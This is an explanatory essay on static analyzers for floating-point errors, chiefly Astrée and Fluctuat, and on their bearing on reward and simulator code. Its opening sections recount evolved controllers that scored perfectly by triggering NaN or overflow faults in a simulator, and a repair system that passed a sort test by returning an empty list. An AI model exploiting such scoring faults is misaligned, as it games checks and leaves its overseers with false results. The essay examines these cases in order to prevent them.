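# Static analyzers for floating-point error and exceptions, applied to reward and simulation code

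## What floating-point analyzers prove and why it matters for reward code

A static analyzer examines a program without running it. Some static analyzers check floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to approximate arithmetic on real numbers. These tools can prove that, for every input in a stated range, a piece of code never overflows, divides by zero or produces an undefined result, or that its answer stays within a computed distance of the exact one. Much of the early work was on flight-control software and mathematical libraries. Physics simulators and the scoring code used to train artificial agents also use floating-point arithmetic, and numerical faults there carry an extra risk because training tends to steer agents toward faults that raise their score.

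### The aircraft arrester

This happened to Robert Feldt at Chalmers University of Technology in 1997. He wanted many different control programs for an arrester, a machine that stops a landing aircraft with a cable attached to two drums of tape. He used genetic programming, a search method that keeps a population of small programs, scores each one and breeds the next generation from the best. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes how each program chose a new brake pressure every 10 m of cable and a simulator calculated the effect on the aircraft. Each program received penalties for running past 335 m, for a cable force above 360 kN, for a deceleration above 2.8 g and for overloading the hook, so a perfect program had a total of zero.

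Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect controllers turned up almost at once, even for heavy bombers, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes whose many authors include Feldt. The paper reports that the controllers produced a force so large that its calculation overflowed and "rolled over" to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the cable, hook or pilot.

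The roll-over is odd because under IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow for floating-point arithmetic, a result too large to store becomes infinity. Infinity exceeds every limit, so the controller should have received a heavy penalty. Integers do roll over, and in 32-bit integer arithmetic 65,536 × 65,536 gives 0. The anecdote therefore suggests that the code used an integer somewhere or converted one number type to another. According to Feldt's 1998 paper, the evolved controllers computed in floating point, and the simulator was a Java port of an older C program. Java's floating-point types also overflow to infinity, but the paper leaves open which type held the force.

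Feldt's earlier account, in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), doesn't mention overflow and says instead that the controllers returned NaN in one particular state of the simulation, which the simulator mishandled. NaN ("not a number") is the IEEE 754 result of an operation such as 0/0. Feldt wrote this five years after the event, whereas the overflow account appeared after twenty-one years. The NaN account also fits the scoring rule better, because every ordered comparison with NaN is false. If the cable force is NaN, a test for whether it exceeds 360 kN is false, and the tests for overrun, deceleration and hook load can fail to trigger in the same way. A force of zero would explain only why the three stress penalties were missing, since an unbraked aircraft runs off the end of the tape (unless the simulator computed motion and stress separately).

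Both stories could describe one fault. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) lists the controllers' building blocks: the four arithmetic operations in all runs, and sine and the exponential function in some. Multiplication or an exponential can overflow to infinity, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. If the simulator kept a running maximum of the force, starting at zero and changing only when a new value was greater, NaN forces would have left that maximum at zero. This is a reconstruction, and neither account gives the faulty line of code. The better-supported version is that a controller returned a NaN and the simulator gave it a perfect score. It remains a guess that an integer or a conversion was involved.

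### Why rare inputs do not stay rare

People in Feldt's field call his scoring code a fitness function. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, is the reward function, a program that takes the environment's state and the agent's action and returns a number. Training adjusts the agent to increase the sum of those numbers.

Optimization changes how often different inputs reach reward code, because behaviour that scores higher becomes more common in the next round. A fault that one input in a million triggers may therefore not stay rare. In ordinary software, where inputs keep arriving at the same rates, the same fault causes about one failure per million uses, and a tester can reasonably give it low priority.

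Feldt's published settings can be used to estimate roughly how fast an exploit spreads. The population held 1,000 programs, and each parent was the best of five drawn at random. If one program has found the exploit and outscores all the others, the expected share of exploiting programs after *n* rounds of selection is about 1 − 0.999^(5^*n*), which comes to 0.5% after one generation, 12% after three and 96% after five. The runs lasted 200 generations. The formula leaves out mutation and recombination, which destroy some copies, and counts generations only from the point when the first exploiting program exists. In Feldt's runs, every solution in the population soon used the exploit. He traced one of them, found the fault, repaired it, reviewed the simulator for other faults and started again. In the 1998 paper he calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure", since one simulator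 scores every program.

Lehman and colleagues report other, similar anecdotes. Students in Texas wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves through an exponential function, so it could select squares extremely far away. Opponents that enlarged their stored board to include such a square ran out of memory and forfeited. A human tester would probably not have tried that move. In another case, a program-repair system had to fix a faulty sorting routine, and the test checked only whether the output was in order. The system produced a routine that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order, much as a NaN force passes a check for forces above a limit. Other exploits in the collection came from method error, the inaccuracy of the simulation scheme itself, rather than from rounding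 or overflow.

### Floating-point arithmetic in brief

A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, about 16 decimal ones, and its largest finite value is about 1.8 × 10^308. Single precision, common on graphics processors, has 24 binary digits and ends at about 3.4 × 10^38. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, IEEE 754 requires the exact result rounded to a representable number, by default the nearest one. Analyzers describe this with a simple model, in which fl(·) stands for the computed result:

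fl(*a* op *b*) = (*a* op *b*)(1 + *e*) + *d*, with |*e*| ≤ *u*

Here *e* is the relative error of the single operation and *u* is the unit roundoff, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single. The term *d* matters only for results very close to zero, where the format can store fewer significant digits. In double precision it never exceeds about 2.5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Because the actual values of *e* and *d* for a given input are unknown, the analyzer uses their limits to calculate how far the final answer could drift. The standard recommends correct rounding for elementary functions such as exp and sin but doesn't require it, so their error depends on the library.

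The model holds unless one of three events occurs: overflow, which gives an infinity; division of a nonzero number by zero, which also gives an infinity; or an invalid operation, such as 0/0, infinity minus infinity or the square root of a negative number, which gives NaN. From here on, "exception" means one of these three. The standard defines two more, for tiny and inexact results, but the model already covers them. Unlike a Python or C++ exception, a floating-point exception does not interrupt the program by default. The processor sets a status flag and continues, and a NaN spreads through most of the arithmetic that follows until the program silently takes the wrong branch at a comparison.

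### Two properties that are easy to confuse

Exception-freedom means that an analyzer has proven that no exception can occur for any input in the stated range. A roundoff bound is a proven upper limit on roundoff error, the difference between the floating-point result and the result of the same formula in exact real arithmetic.

For example, a simulated vehicle might earn a reward for each metre of progress. The code computes the new position as *x* + *v*·*dt* and the reward as the new position minus the old one, all in single precision. If *x* is between 16,384 and 32,768 m, the speed *v* is 0.2 m/s and the time step *dt* is 2 ms, the true progress per step is 0.4 mm. Exception-freedom is easy to prove here, since no number in the calculation goes much above 32,768. But neighbouring single-precision numbers in that range are about 1.95 mm apart, so adding 0.4 mm gives back the old position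 exactly, and the reward is 0 at every step. An analyzer would correctly report a roundoff bound of about 0.98 mm, half the spacing, which is more than twice the progress the code is supposed to measure.

A large bound like this one at least warns the programmer. A proof of exception-freedom alone would have given no hint of trouble.

Roundoff bounds, in turn, depend on the absence of overflow. The rounding model limits the relative error of squaring a number to at most *u*, but in double precision the square of 10^200 is infinity, so the bound does not apply. A tool that reports roundoff bounds must therefore also rule out overflow, or assume that someone else has.

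### Soundness, input ranges and false alarms

Testing cannot establish either property. Feldt ran each of his finished controllers on 10,000 simulated aircraft, combining 100 masses with 100 speeds, but there are roughly 2.5 × 10^15 double-precision numbers between 64 and 100 m/s alone. Directed search does better than a grid. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) describes a test generator by Nigel Tracey and colleagues that searched a real safety-critical system for inputs that raise run-time exceptions (in the programming-language sense), and found some. They meant it as an aid to proofs that no such inputs exist. Finding one shows that the proof must fail, but a search that finds none does not prove that there are none.

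A sound analyzer reports every possible error of the kind it checks for, provided its stated assumptions hold. If it reports no possible overflow, none can occur. It can also raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that no real execution can produce.

Interval arithmetic shows where false alarms come from. The analyzer stores each variable as a lower and an upper bound and computes with the bounds. The sum of [*a*, *b*] and [*c*, *d*] is [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]; the difference is [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]. A careful implementation rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that its own rounding can't exclude a possible value. The method is fast and sound, but it doesn't track how values are related. If *x* lies in [0, 1], then *x* − *x* evaluates to [−1, 1], because the rule allows the two occurrences of *x* to have different values.

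Suppose a reward contains 1/(*x*² − *x* + 1), with *x* between 0 and 2. The denominator never falls below 0.75. Interval arithmetic puts *x*² in [0, 4] and the whole denominator in [−1, 5], which contains zero, so the analyzer warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. Cutting the input range into four equal pieces and analyzing each one separately removes the warning, because the lowest bound is then 0.25, on the piece from 0.5 to 1. Analyzing four pieces takes little compute, but the same cut for ten variables gives more than a million boxes. This is one reason why several tools replace intervals with affine forms, which keep track of the link between the two occurrences of *x*.

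An analyzer's proof holds only for the input range the user supplies. To prove Feldt's simulator exception-free, someone would have had to state a range for the brake pressure, say from zero to the maximum that the hydraulics allow. No such range includes NaN. The proof might well have succeeded, but the exploit would still have worked, because nothing kept the evolved controllers' outputs within the assumed range. The program has to enforce the range itself. A check that rejects a pressure if it is below zero or above the maximum lets NaN through, since both comparisons are false. Accepting a pressure only if it is at least zero and at most the maximum stops NaN, because it fails those comparisons too.

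No analyzer can be sound, fully automatic and exact for all programs. If we add a division by zero to the end of a program that otherwise raises no exceptions, an exact analyzer would have to decide whether the program ever reaches its end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

Each tool therefore can raise false alarms, needs hints from the user, or accepts only a restricted kind of program. The last restriction is severe for tools that bound roundoff error. *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub* (Gilot, Wrigstad and Darulova, 2025) notes that these tools mostly handle individual functions, with little or no support for loops and conditionals. Its survey of 447,209 randomly sampled projects found floating-point code in more than 62% of them. Most of the functions were small, and conditionals and function calls were more common than loops. FPBench, the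 usual benchmark suite for such tools, has fewer conditionals and more calls to elementary functions than the surveyed code, so a good result on it may not carry over to everyday code. The survey excluded Python, in which much reward code is written, because the type of a variable is often unknown until the program runs. A single reward function may well be short enough for these tools, but the simulator that supplies its inputs is usually far larger and feeds the result of each time step into the next.

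## Astrée: proving flight-control code free of floating-point exceptions

Astrée is a static analyzer for programs written in C. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing it in November 2001 and soon specialized it for Airbus's flight-control software. Astrée takes a whole program and ranges for its inputs, and lists every operation that might cause a run-time error. The list covers floating-point exceptions and other faults, such as reading past the end of an array. If the list is empty, the program is exception-free for those input ranges.

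The project's web page, École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, dates Astrée's first complete proof to November 2003. The proof covered the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, and took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Airbus France began using Astrée on the A380's software at the end of 2004, a few months before the plane first flew.

The final run of the A340 proof was completely automatic, but specialists had first spent two years fitting the tool to this kind of program. Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues describe this work in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003). They chose a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so that they could presume every alarm to be false. Their existing analyzer gave 1,200 alarms. They traced samples by hand to where the analysis had lost information, improved the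 analyzer there and reran it, repeating this until 11 alarms remained.

Figures for other programs also appear in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by the tool's developers, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005), and in *Astrée: from Research to Industry*, by two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris (2007).

| Program | Lines of C | Alarms, first run | Alarms, last run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control software, Blanchet and colleagues | 132,000 | 1,200 | 11 (3 for some versions) | 1 h 40 min |
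| A340 flight control, École Normale Supérieure | 132,000 | not given | 0 | 1 h 20 min |
| Control software, Cousot and colleagues | 70,000 | not given | 0 | 46 min |
| Same | 226,000 | not given | 0 | 3 h 57 min |
| Same | 400,000 | not given | 0 | 11 h 48 min |
| Airbus control software, Delmas and Souyris | 200,000 | 467 | 0 | about 6 h |

The largest programs on record are Airbus programs of up to a million lines, from which the team removed all false alarms (Miné 2012, *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*). Miné adds that Astrée accepts a large class of C programs but can't analyze most of them precisely and efficiently.

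### How the analysis handles a loop

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. Starting from the program's entry point, it computes for each point in the code a set that contains every value the variables can have there. It updates the set at each assignment. At a conditional, it analyzes both branches and merges the results into one set that contains both. It analyzes a function's body again at every call, so the analysis would never end if a function called itself without limit.

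Loops are harder to analyze. A flight-control program is one endless loop that reads the sensors, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick, so an analyzer can't follow every pass. It looks instead for a loop invariant, a set that contains all the variables' possible values on entry to the loop and that no single pass can take them out of. The values then stay in that set after any number of passes.

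In a demonstration program on the project's page, a variable *X* starts at 5, and each pass of a loop replaces it with 0.9*X* + 35. The first pass takes *X* from 5 to 39.5, so the analyzer's range grows to [5, 39.5]. The next two passes raise the upper bound to 70.55 and then 98.495. In exact arithmetic, the upper bound approaches 350 but never reaches it.

Widening is a deliberate jump to a larger range that brings this process to an end. The crudest kind replaces any limit that is still growing with infinity, which here would cause a false alarm for overflow. Blanchet and colleagues let the limit climb a fixed ladder of thresholds. With the thresholds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the analysis goes like this:

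1. The first pass gives [5, 39.5]. The upper limit has grown, so the analyzer raises it to the next threshold, 100.
2. A pass from [5, 100] can reach 125, which is outside the range. The analyzer raises the limit to 1,000.
3. A pass from [5, 1,000] gives values between 39.5 and 935. These are inside the range, so [5, 1,000] is a loop invariant.

Astrée also adds the possible rounding error of each operation, which is less than 0.0001 here and does not change the result. It has issued no warnings so far. It now starts from the invariant and checks every operation in one more pass, run in a separate checking mode. The product is at most 900 and the sum at most 935, far below the single-precision limit, so Astrée raises no alarm. The invariant is nearly three times as wide as it needs to be, but this does not matter for ruling out overflow.

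For an update *X* := α*X* + β with α between 0 and 1, the method succeeds if some finite threshold is at least as large as both the starting value and |β|/(1 − α), which is 350 in the example. With a coefficient of 1.1, no threshold would work, because 1.1*M* + 35 exceeds *M* for every positive *M*. The alarm would then be true, because the loop overflows single precision after about 870 passes, which takes under nine seconds at one pass every 10 ms.

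### Domains that fit control code

Intervals were not enough for real flight software, so the developers added other abstract domains, each suited to a pattern they had found in the code.

The octagon domain stores limits on sums and differences of two variables, in the form ±*X* ± *Y* ≤ *c*. Cousot and colleagues illustrate it with a rate limiter whose output *Y* follows an input *X* between −128 and 128 but moves by at most *D* per tick, where *D* is between 0 and 16. The program saves the old output as *S*, computes *R* = *X* − *S*, and sets *Y* to *S* + *D* if *R* is at least *D*. The output can't exceed 128 because it never overshoots the input. An interval analysis keeps separate ranges for *R* and *S*, so it can't rule out that *S* is already at its upper limit when the program adds another 16, and the computed limit rises on every pass. An octagon records that *R* + *S* lies between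 −128 and 128. With this constraint, Astrée can show that an output within ±*M* before a pass is still within ±*M* afterward, for any *M* of at least 144. After widening, it reports a range of ±261.

The time octagons take grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée applies them to small groups of variables that occur together in the code. In the 132,000-line program, it formed 2,600 groups of about four variables each, but only 400 of the groups improved the result. Keeping only those 400 cut the analysis from 100 minutes to 40.

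Linearization can give a tighter range for an expression that repeats a variable. If *x* is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *x* − 0.2*x* between −0.2 and 1. Astrée rewrites the expression as 0.8*x* and gets the correct range, 0 to 0.8. This algebra is valid for real numbers but not for floating-point ones, so the analyzer adds an error term for each operation. For example, (*x* + *y*) + *z* becomes *x* + *y* + *z* + ε₁ + ε₂, where the rounding model bounds each ε. Astrée uses the rewritten form only if plain interval evaluation has already shown that the original expression can't raise an exception. The error terms are valid only if the compiler keeps the operations as written. A fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds once instead of twice, can give a slightly different result, and Blanchet and colleagues say the compiler shouldn't use it.

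Digital filters needed a domain of their own. A filter smooths a signal by combining recent inputs with its own earlier outputs. The demonstration program feeds the *X* of the loop above into a filter that computes

*P* := 1.5*S*₀ − 0.7*S*₁ + *t*

where *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the last two outputs and *t* combines the last three inputs. If the inputs stay between 0 and 350, *t* lies between −245 and 315. Intervals fail badly here. If both earlier outputs are within ±*M*, the new one can be as large as 2.2*M* + 315 as far as interval arithmetic can tell, so the limit more than doubles on each pass. The true output settles at 350.

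Each pass of such a filter rotates and shrinks the set of possible output pairs. A box doesn't survive this, because a corner always sticks out after the rotation, but an ellipse of the right shape does. For an update *X*′ = *aX* − *bY* + *t* with 0 < *b* < 1 and *a*² < 4*b*, Blanchet and colleagues use the ellipse

*X*² − *aXY* + *bY*² ≤ *k*

In exact arithmetic, one pass changes √*k* to at most √*b*·√*k* + *t*ₘ, where *t*ₘ is the limit on |*t*|. Like 0.9*X* + 35, this is a multiplier below 1 plus a constant, so it settles in the same way, at √*k* = *t*ₘ/(1 − √*b*). With *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.7 and *t*ₘ = 315, √*k* is about 1,928 and the ellipse limits the output to about ±4,350. Astrée's version also allows for rounding. A refinement treats the most recent inputs separately and uses the ellipse only for the older ones, and the project's page reports a range of ±1,327.05 for this program.

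The arithmetic-geometric progression domain bounds rounding errors that accumulate over time. One of Cousot and colleagues' examples updates a variable *B* to, in effect, 0.99*B* + 0.005*A* + 0.005*X*, where the external inputs are between −20 and 20. The weights add up to 1, so in exact arithmetic *B* never leaves that range. But rounding could push it out by a tiny amount on each tick, so no finite limit is safe over an endless run. The domain computes how much the largest possible value can grow in one tick, here by a factor of *a* = 1.00000011921 plus a negligible constant, which makes the limit after *n* ticks about 20*a*ⁿ. The user specifies a maximum run of 3,600,000 ticks, or ten hours at 10 ms per tick, and Astrée derives a bound of 30.72 on |*B*|. By the same formula, the limit would exceed the largest single-precision number after about 720 million ticks, or 83 days.

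In all these domains, Astrée includes rounding errors in the range it computes for each variable. It doesn't report them separately, so it gives no roundoff bound.

### Removing the alarms at Airbus

Blanchet and colleagues estimated that, in a program of a few hundred thousand lines, checking false alarms on 5% of the operations by hand would take several person-years. Delmas and Souyris describe how engineers therefore tried to make Astrée itself prove as much as possible. Starting from an alarm, the engineers traced the computed ranges of the variables involved back through the program until they found a range that jumped for no good reason. They then copied that code into a small test program, experimented with settings, and applied the solution to the full analysis.

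The first cause of alarms the engineers identified was a small routine called SYNC. For inputs between about −5,000 and 6,700, the analysis computed an output range of −1,000,000 to 1,400,000 after one use of the routine. After a second use, the range covered all of single precision. No setting helped, so the engineers sent their example to Astrée's developers, who found that the tool was widening too often for this code and added an option to widen less often. Halving the frequency removed every alarm connected with SYNC and cut the total from 467 to 327.

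The second source of alarms was a function that interpolates in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries differed by more than 1. But Astrée had stored the table index as a range, which mixed all the entries together, so it calculated that the divisor could be anywhere from 0 to 45. The engineers added two directives to the source code to make Astrée analyze each index separately. Because many later alarms had depended on the function's result, the total fell to 11.

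Some of the 11 alarms were real. In one place the program checks that two hardware registers each hold at least 25, then divides by their sum. The hardware can change a register between the check and the division, so the sum can be zero. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas, 2007) describes another real alarm, apparently in the same program, caused by an integer constant too large for the variable that receives it. Most compilers cope with this, though the C standard doesn't specify the result. In *Astrée: Proving the Absence of Runtime Errors* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010), AbsInt, the German company that now develops Astrée, summarizes the case as 467 false alarms reduced to zero, which leaves out the real ones.

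The Airbus engineers needed help from Astrée's developers for SYNC and for a second program, which reformats data and lies at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. Their account therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that non-experts from industry can reach zero alarms.

### What a remaining alarm leaves unproved

In a two-line example from Souyris and Delmas, *X* is an integer between 0 and 10, and the program computes *Y* = 1/*X* and then *Z* = 1/*X*. Astrée reports a possible division by zero in the first line but nothing in the second, because after an alarm it analyzes only the executions in which the error did not happen. By the second line, *X* is therefore between 1 and 10.

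The reason is that C leaves a program's behaviour undefined after many errors. A write past the end of an array may overwrite anything, and no analyzer could sensibly predict the result. According to Kästner and colleagues, Astrée treats floating-point overflow the same way. When an integer overflows, the outcome is predictable, so Astrée also follows the wrapped value, which the 2003 version didn't do.

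A run that ends with alarms therefore proves only that the first such error, if there is one, happens at one of the flagged operations. If engineers show that every alarm is false, the proof is complete, although part of it rests on human reasoning. If any alarm is real, the analysis doesn't cover what the program does after that error.

This matters for floating-point code because it normally keeps running after an exception. Suppose a controller like Feldt's could divide zero by zero. Astrée would give an alarm at the division and consider only ordinary numbers from there on. It would give no alarm at the comparison of the cable force with its limit, where the NaN caused the failure, so a programmer who dismissed the first alarm as harmless would get no second warning.

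Even when Astrée raises no alarms, its result assumes that inputs stay within their stated ranges and, as Cousot and colleagues mention, that floating-point values from outside the program are not NaN. Users can also declare facts that Astrée accepts without proof unless it can show that they are always false. Kästner and colleagues note that the final report lists all these hypotheses so that someone can recheck them when the system changes. Souyris and Delmas write that even when all the hypotheses hold, the result is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe".

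### Stubs and restrictions

An analyzer that follows every operation needs the source code of every function. The compiler supplied the sine and cosine functions in the Airbus program without C source, so Delmas and Souyris wrote stubs, short replacements that describe only the behavior the analysis requires. Their stub for sine returns an unspecified number *y* and declares that *y* is between −1 and 1.

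A stub that gives a range for the result without testing the argument is sound for sine as long as the argument is finite. For the logarithm, it would hide a real exception, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and that of a negative number is NaN. The logarithm stub should first assert that the argument is positive. Newer versions of Astrée can generate stubs automatically. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 24.04* shows that this is the default setting and that it also covers assembly functions the user has told Astrée to filter out. The proof is then about the stub, so someone still has to make sure that the real function behaves like it.

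The early tool accepted only a restricted form of C, which Cousot and colleagues say excluded dynamic memory allocation (requesting memory while the program runs), recursion without a fixed limit, backward jumps, C libraries and union types, which let several variables share the same memory. Safety-critical software mostly avoids these features. Union types were the first of these features to be supported, through a new memory model that Miné described in *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs* (2006). AbsInt began selling Astrée in 2009, and a year later Kästner and colleagues reported that it still excluded dynamic memory allocation and unbounded recursion.

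Astrée now accepts at least some use of dynamic memory, as AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* (2025) includes a check on calls to the standard allocation functions. The same version handles programs with several processes, which the original tool couldn't, and supports C++ up to the 2023 standard. AbsInt warned in an earlier announcement that the C++ analysis has the same restrictions as the C analysis, and that heavy use of templates and other abstractions can lead to unsatisfactory running times and results.

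Some of the 2025 changes concern numerical code. Users can now supply their own widening thresholds, such as 350 for the loop above. Astrée can also automatically analyze a loop pass by pass instead of summarizing it, within a limit on computation. It now bounds *a*/(*a* + *e*) between 0 and 1 when both terms are positive. This form often appears in normalized scores. With *a* and *e* both between 1 and 10, plain interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 5.

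### An outside test

Nearly all the results so far come from Astrée's developers or their main customer. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested the tool independently, in an exercise described in Black's *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*. To pass, a tool must produce findings for at least 75% of the places in the code where a fault could be, with no incorrect findings, and its makers must claim that it is sound. Astrée passed, as did another C analyzer, Frama-C with its Eva plug-in.

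The test programs came from Juliet 1.3, a public collection of small programs with deliberate faults. AbsInt counts 18,954 faulty places in the sets it used and says Astrée reported all of them. NIST also used the tools' output to find thousands of mistakes in Juliet's list of known errors. This is good evidence that Astrée's implementation matches its theory, at least on small programs. It is weaker evidence about how Astrée handles floating-point code, because the fault types AbsInt names are mostly memory and integer errors, along with division by zero. Tests on small programs also can't show how many false alarms Astrée would raise on a large one.

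### What a physics simulator lacks

The Astrée papers above deal with control software, so any comparison with a simulator is an inference from how the method works. Some of the features that made flight code provable carry over. Souyris and Delmas mention a fixed schedule, with a tick of, for instance, 10 ms, and a maximum mission length. Many simulators also use a fixed time step, and training usually ends an episode after a set number of steps, which limits the step count just as a maximum mission length limits the number of clock ticks.

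A simulator's data and loops suit Astrée less well. Flight code keeps its state in a fixed set of variables, and its inner loops are short. A general-purpose simulator typically reads a description of the robot when it starts, allocates arrays to match, and may repeat a contact calculation until the answer stops changing. Astrée would have to cover every possible array size and number of repetitions unless the user fixed one robot model and limited the repetitions.

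The filter domain comes closer to fitting simulation code. For a frictionless mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *c*, a common scheme with time step *dt* computes the next position as (2 − *c*·*dt*²/*m*)*x* − *y*, where *x* is the current position and *y* the previous one. This has the form of a filter with *b* = 1, but the ellipse argument requires *b* to be less than 1. At *b* = 1, earlier rounding errors don't shrink from one pass to the next, so the domain cannot bound their sum. Friction brings *b* below 1, which would make the proof work for a single spring. But in a robot with many joints, the coefficients change with its posture and with every contact, so the fixed ellipse no longer applies.

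The largest difference is that a simulator computes the physical state that flight software reads from sensors. The A340's flight software receives speed from a sensor whose range the engineers declared, so Astrée did not have to prove that the speed stays within limits. A simulator computes the aircraft's speed at each step from its speed at the previous step, and the analyzer has to find a bound itself. A programmer can supply one by limiting each velocity at every step, with a test that also rejects NaN. The next step then starts from a known range, much like that of a sensor reading.

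## Fluctuat: tracking rounding error through control code and its branches

Fluctuat, a static analyzer from the French research institute CEA LIST, measures how far rounding has moved a program's numbers from the exact answer, while Astrée shows that the numbers stay in range. For each variable, Fluctuat reports a range of values and a roundoff bound, and it shows which lines of the program contributed most to that bound. It reads C, and Goubault and Putot report in *Fluctuat* (2013) that it also reads Ada.

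### A reactor filter and an engine controller

*Static Analysis of the Accuracy in Control Systems* (Goubault, Putot and colleagues, 2007) describes tests on code from IRSN, the French institute for radiological protection and nuclear safety, and from Hispano-Suiza, which makes aircraft engine controls.

IRSN's code came from the kind of system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The system monitors pressures, temperatures and neutron flux, and must stop the reactor within half a second if a computed value leaves its permitted range. Noise in the readings could delay a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one, so the software samples the key parameters every 50 ms and smooths the most sensitive one by fitting a straight line to its recent values. This filter runs in single precision, and IRSN wanted to know how much rounding error it adds.

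The number of past readings in the fit changes from cycle to cycle. The team relied on a separate argument that this number has a maximum, and analyzed a simplified filter in which each input could range from 8.42 to 22.4. Fluctuat put the output between 3.912 and 26.907, with a roundoff error of at most 0.000191. This output range is too wide because the analysis allowed the input to jump from one extreme to the other within 50 ms. The team then added an assertion, a line in the source code that the analyzer treats as true, that each input exceeds the previous one by between 0 and 0.01. This narrowed the output range to 8.33 to 22.5, which holds only for a signal that never falls, and left the roundoff bound at 0.000191.

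Hispano-Suiza supplied a square-root routine that improves an estimate until two successive values nearly agree. The source code does not fix the number of passes. For inputs between 0.1 and 20, Fluctuat proved that the loop makes between one and six passes and that the roundoff error is at most 2.56 × 10⁻¹³. To obtain these bounds, it had to split the input range into 100,000 pieces and analyze each one separately. Repeating the analysis with an input error of up to 10⁻⁸ took about ten minutes on a 1 GHz laptop.

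But the routine was meant for inputs from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁵⁰. Fluctuat can also follow a single execution instead of a range of inputs, and in this mode the team found that the routine could need 95 passes. That was too slow for an engine controller, and Hispano-Suiza has since changed the algorithm.

The largest Hispano-Suiza program was a fan-speed controller for a military engine, with 2,358 lines of C and 269 floating-point variables. The team reported only single executions of it, on the scenarios used to certify the program. In one of them, with 2,500 successive inputs covering 50 seconds, the error in the fuel-flow command never exceeded 0.001. That result does not bound the error for other inputs. Goubault and colleagues were still working on ranges of inputs, and they warned that the controller's integrator, which adds up a signal over time, is hard to analyze.

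### A real value, a floating-point value and an error

Fluctuat tracks each variable's floating-point value, the value it would have in exact real arithmetic, and the difference between the two. It splits this difference into one term for each operation that contributed to it.

Suppose *x* should be 3 but line 1 of a program has made it 3.001, and *y* should be 2 but line 2 has made it 2.002. Fluctuat would calculate their sum and product as follows:

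| Operation | Real value | Value with earlier errors | Error from line 1 | Error from line 2 | Errors multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 5 | 5.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |
| *x* × *y* | 6 | 6.008002 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.000002 |

The addition passes both errors on unchanged. The multiplication scales the error in *x* by 2 and the error in *y* by 3, and adds a tiny term that can't be attributed to either line alone. Each operation also adds a term for its own rounding, here at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision. A programmer who wants a more accurate product can see that line 2 causes three quarters of the error.

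In a real analysis, the variables have ranges instead of single values, and Fluctuat stores these as affine forms. If *x* lies between 0 and 2, its affine form is 1 + ε₁, where ε₁ is a noise symbol, an unknown number between −1 and 1. If the program then computes *y* = 0.75*x*, the form of *y* is 0.75 + 0.75ε₁. The shared symbol records that the two variables move together:

- *x* + *y* = 1.75 + 1.75ε₁, which lies between 0 and 3.5.
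- *x* − *y* = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives −1.5 to 2.
- *x* − *x* = (1 − 1) + (1 − 1)ε₁ = 0. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2.

Multiplication is harder because the product of two noise symbols doesn't fit into an affine form. The denominator *x*² − *x* + 1, for which interval arithmetic gave a false alarm in the first section, shows what happens. With *x* = 1 + ε₁, the square is 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₁². Since ε₁² lies between 0 and 1, the analyzer can replace it with 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, where ε₂ is a new symbol. The denominator becomes

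(1.5 + 2ε₁ + 0.5ε₂) − (1 + ε₁) + 1 = 1.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂

and lies between 0 and 3. This is narrower than the interval result but still touches zero, so the false alarm would remain. But if we cut the input range in half at *x* = 1, the same method gives 0.75 to 1 for the lower half and 0.75 to 3 for the upper half. Neither range contains zero, so the alarm disappears with two pieces instead of the four used with intervals.

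Together, affine forms that share symbols describe a zonotope, a flat-sided shape symmetric about its centre. With two variables, the zonotope is a polygon that can capture a linear relation between them, which a box would miss.

The 2007 version of Fluctuat used affine forms for values but intervals for errors. *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations* (Goubault and Putot, 2011) uses affine forms for both. In its example, a program computes *x* − 0.75*x* in double precision, with *x* between 0 and 2. With intervals, the roundoff bound is 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, a third of it from the multiplication and the rest from the subtraction. With affine forms, Fluctuat can prove that the two numbers being subtracted are within a factor of two of each other. Subtracting such numbers causes no rounding, so the bound falls to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

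### Loops and library calls

Fluctuat first unrolls a loop by analyzing a chosen number of passes as if the program contained that many copies of the loop's body. It then merges the results of successive passes until another pass adds nothing new. This stable result, called a fixpoint, is a loop invariant like the ones Astrée computes. If merging goes on too long, Fluctuat uses widening, as Astrée does.

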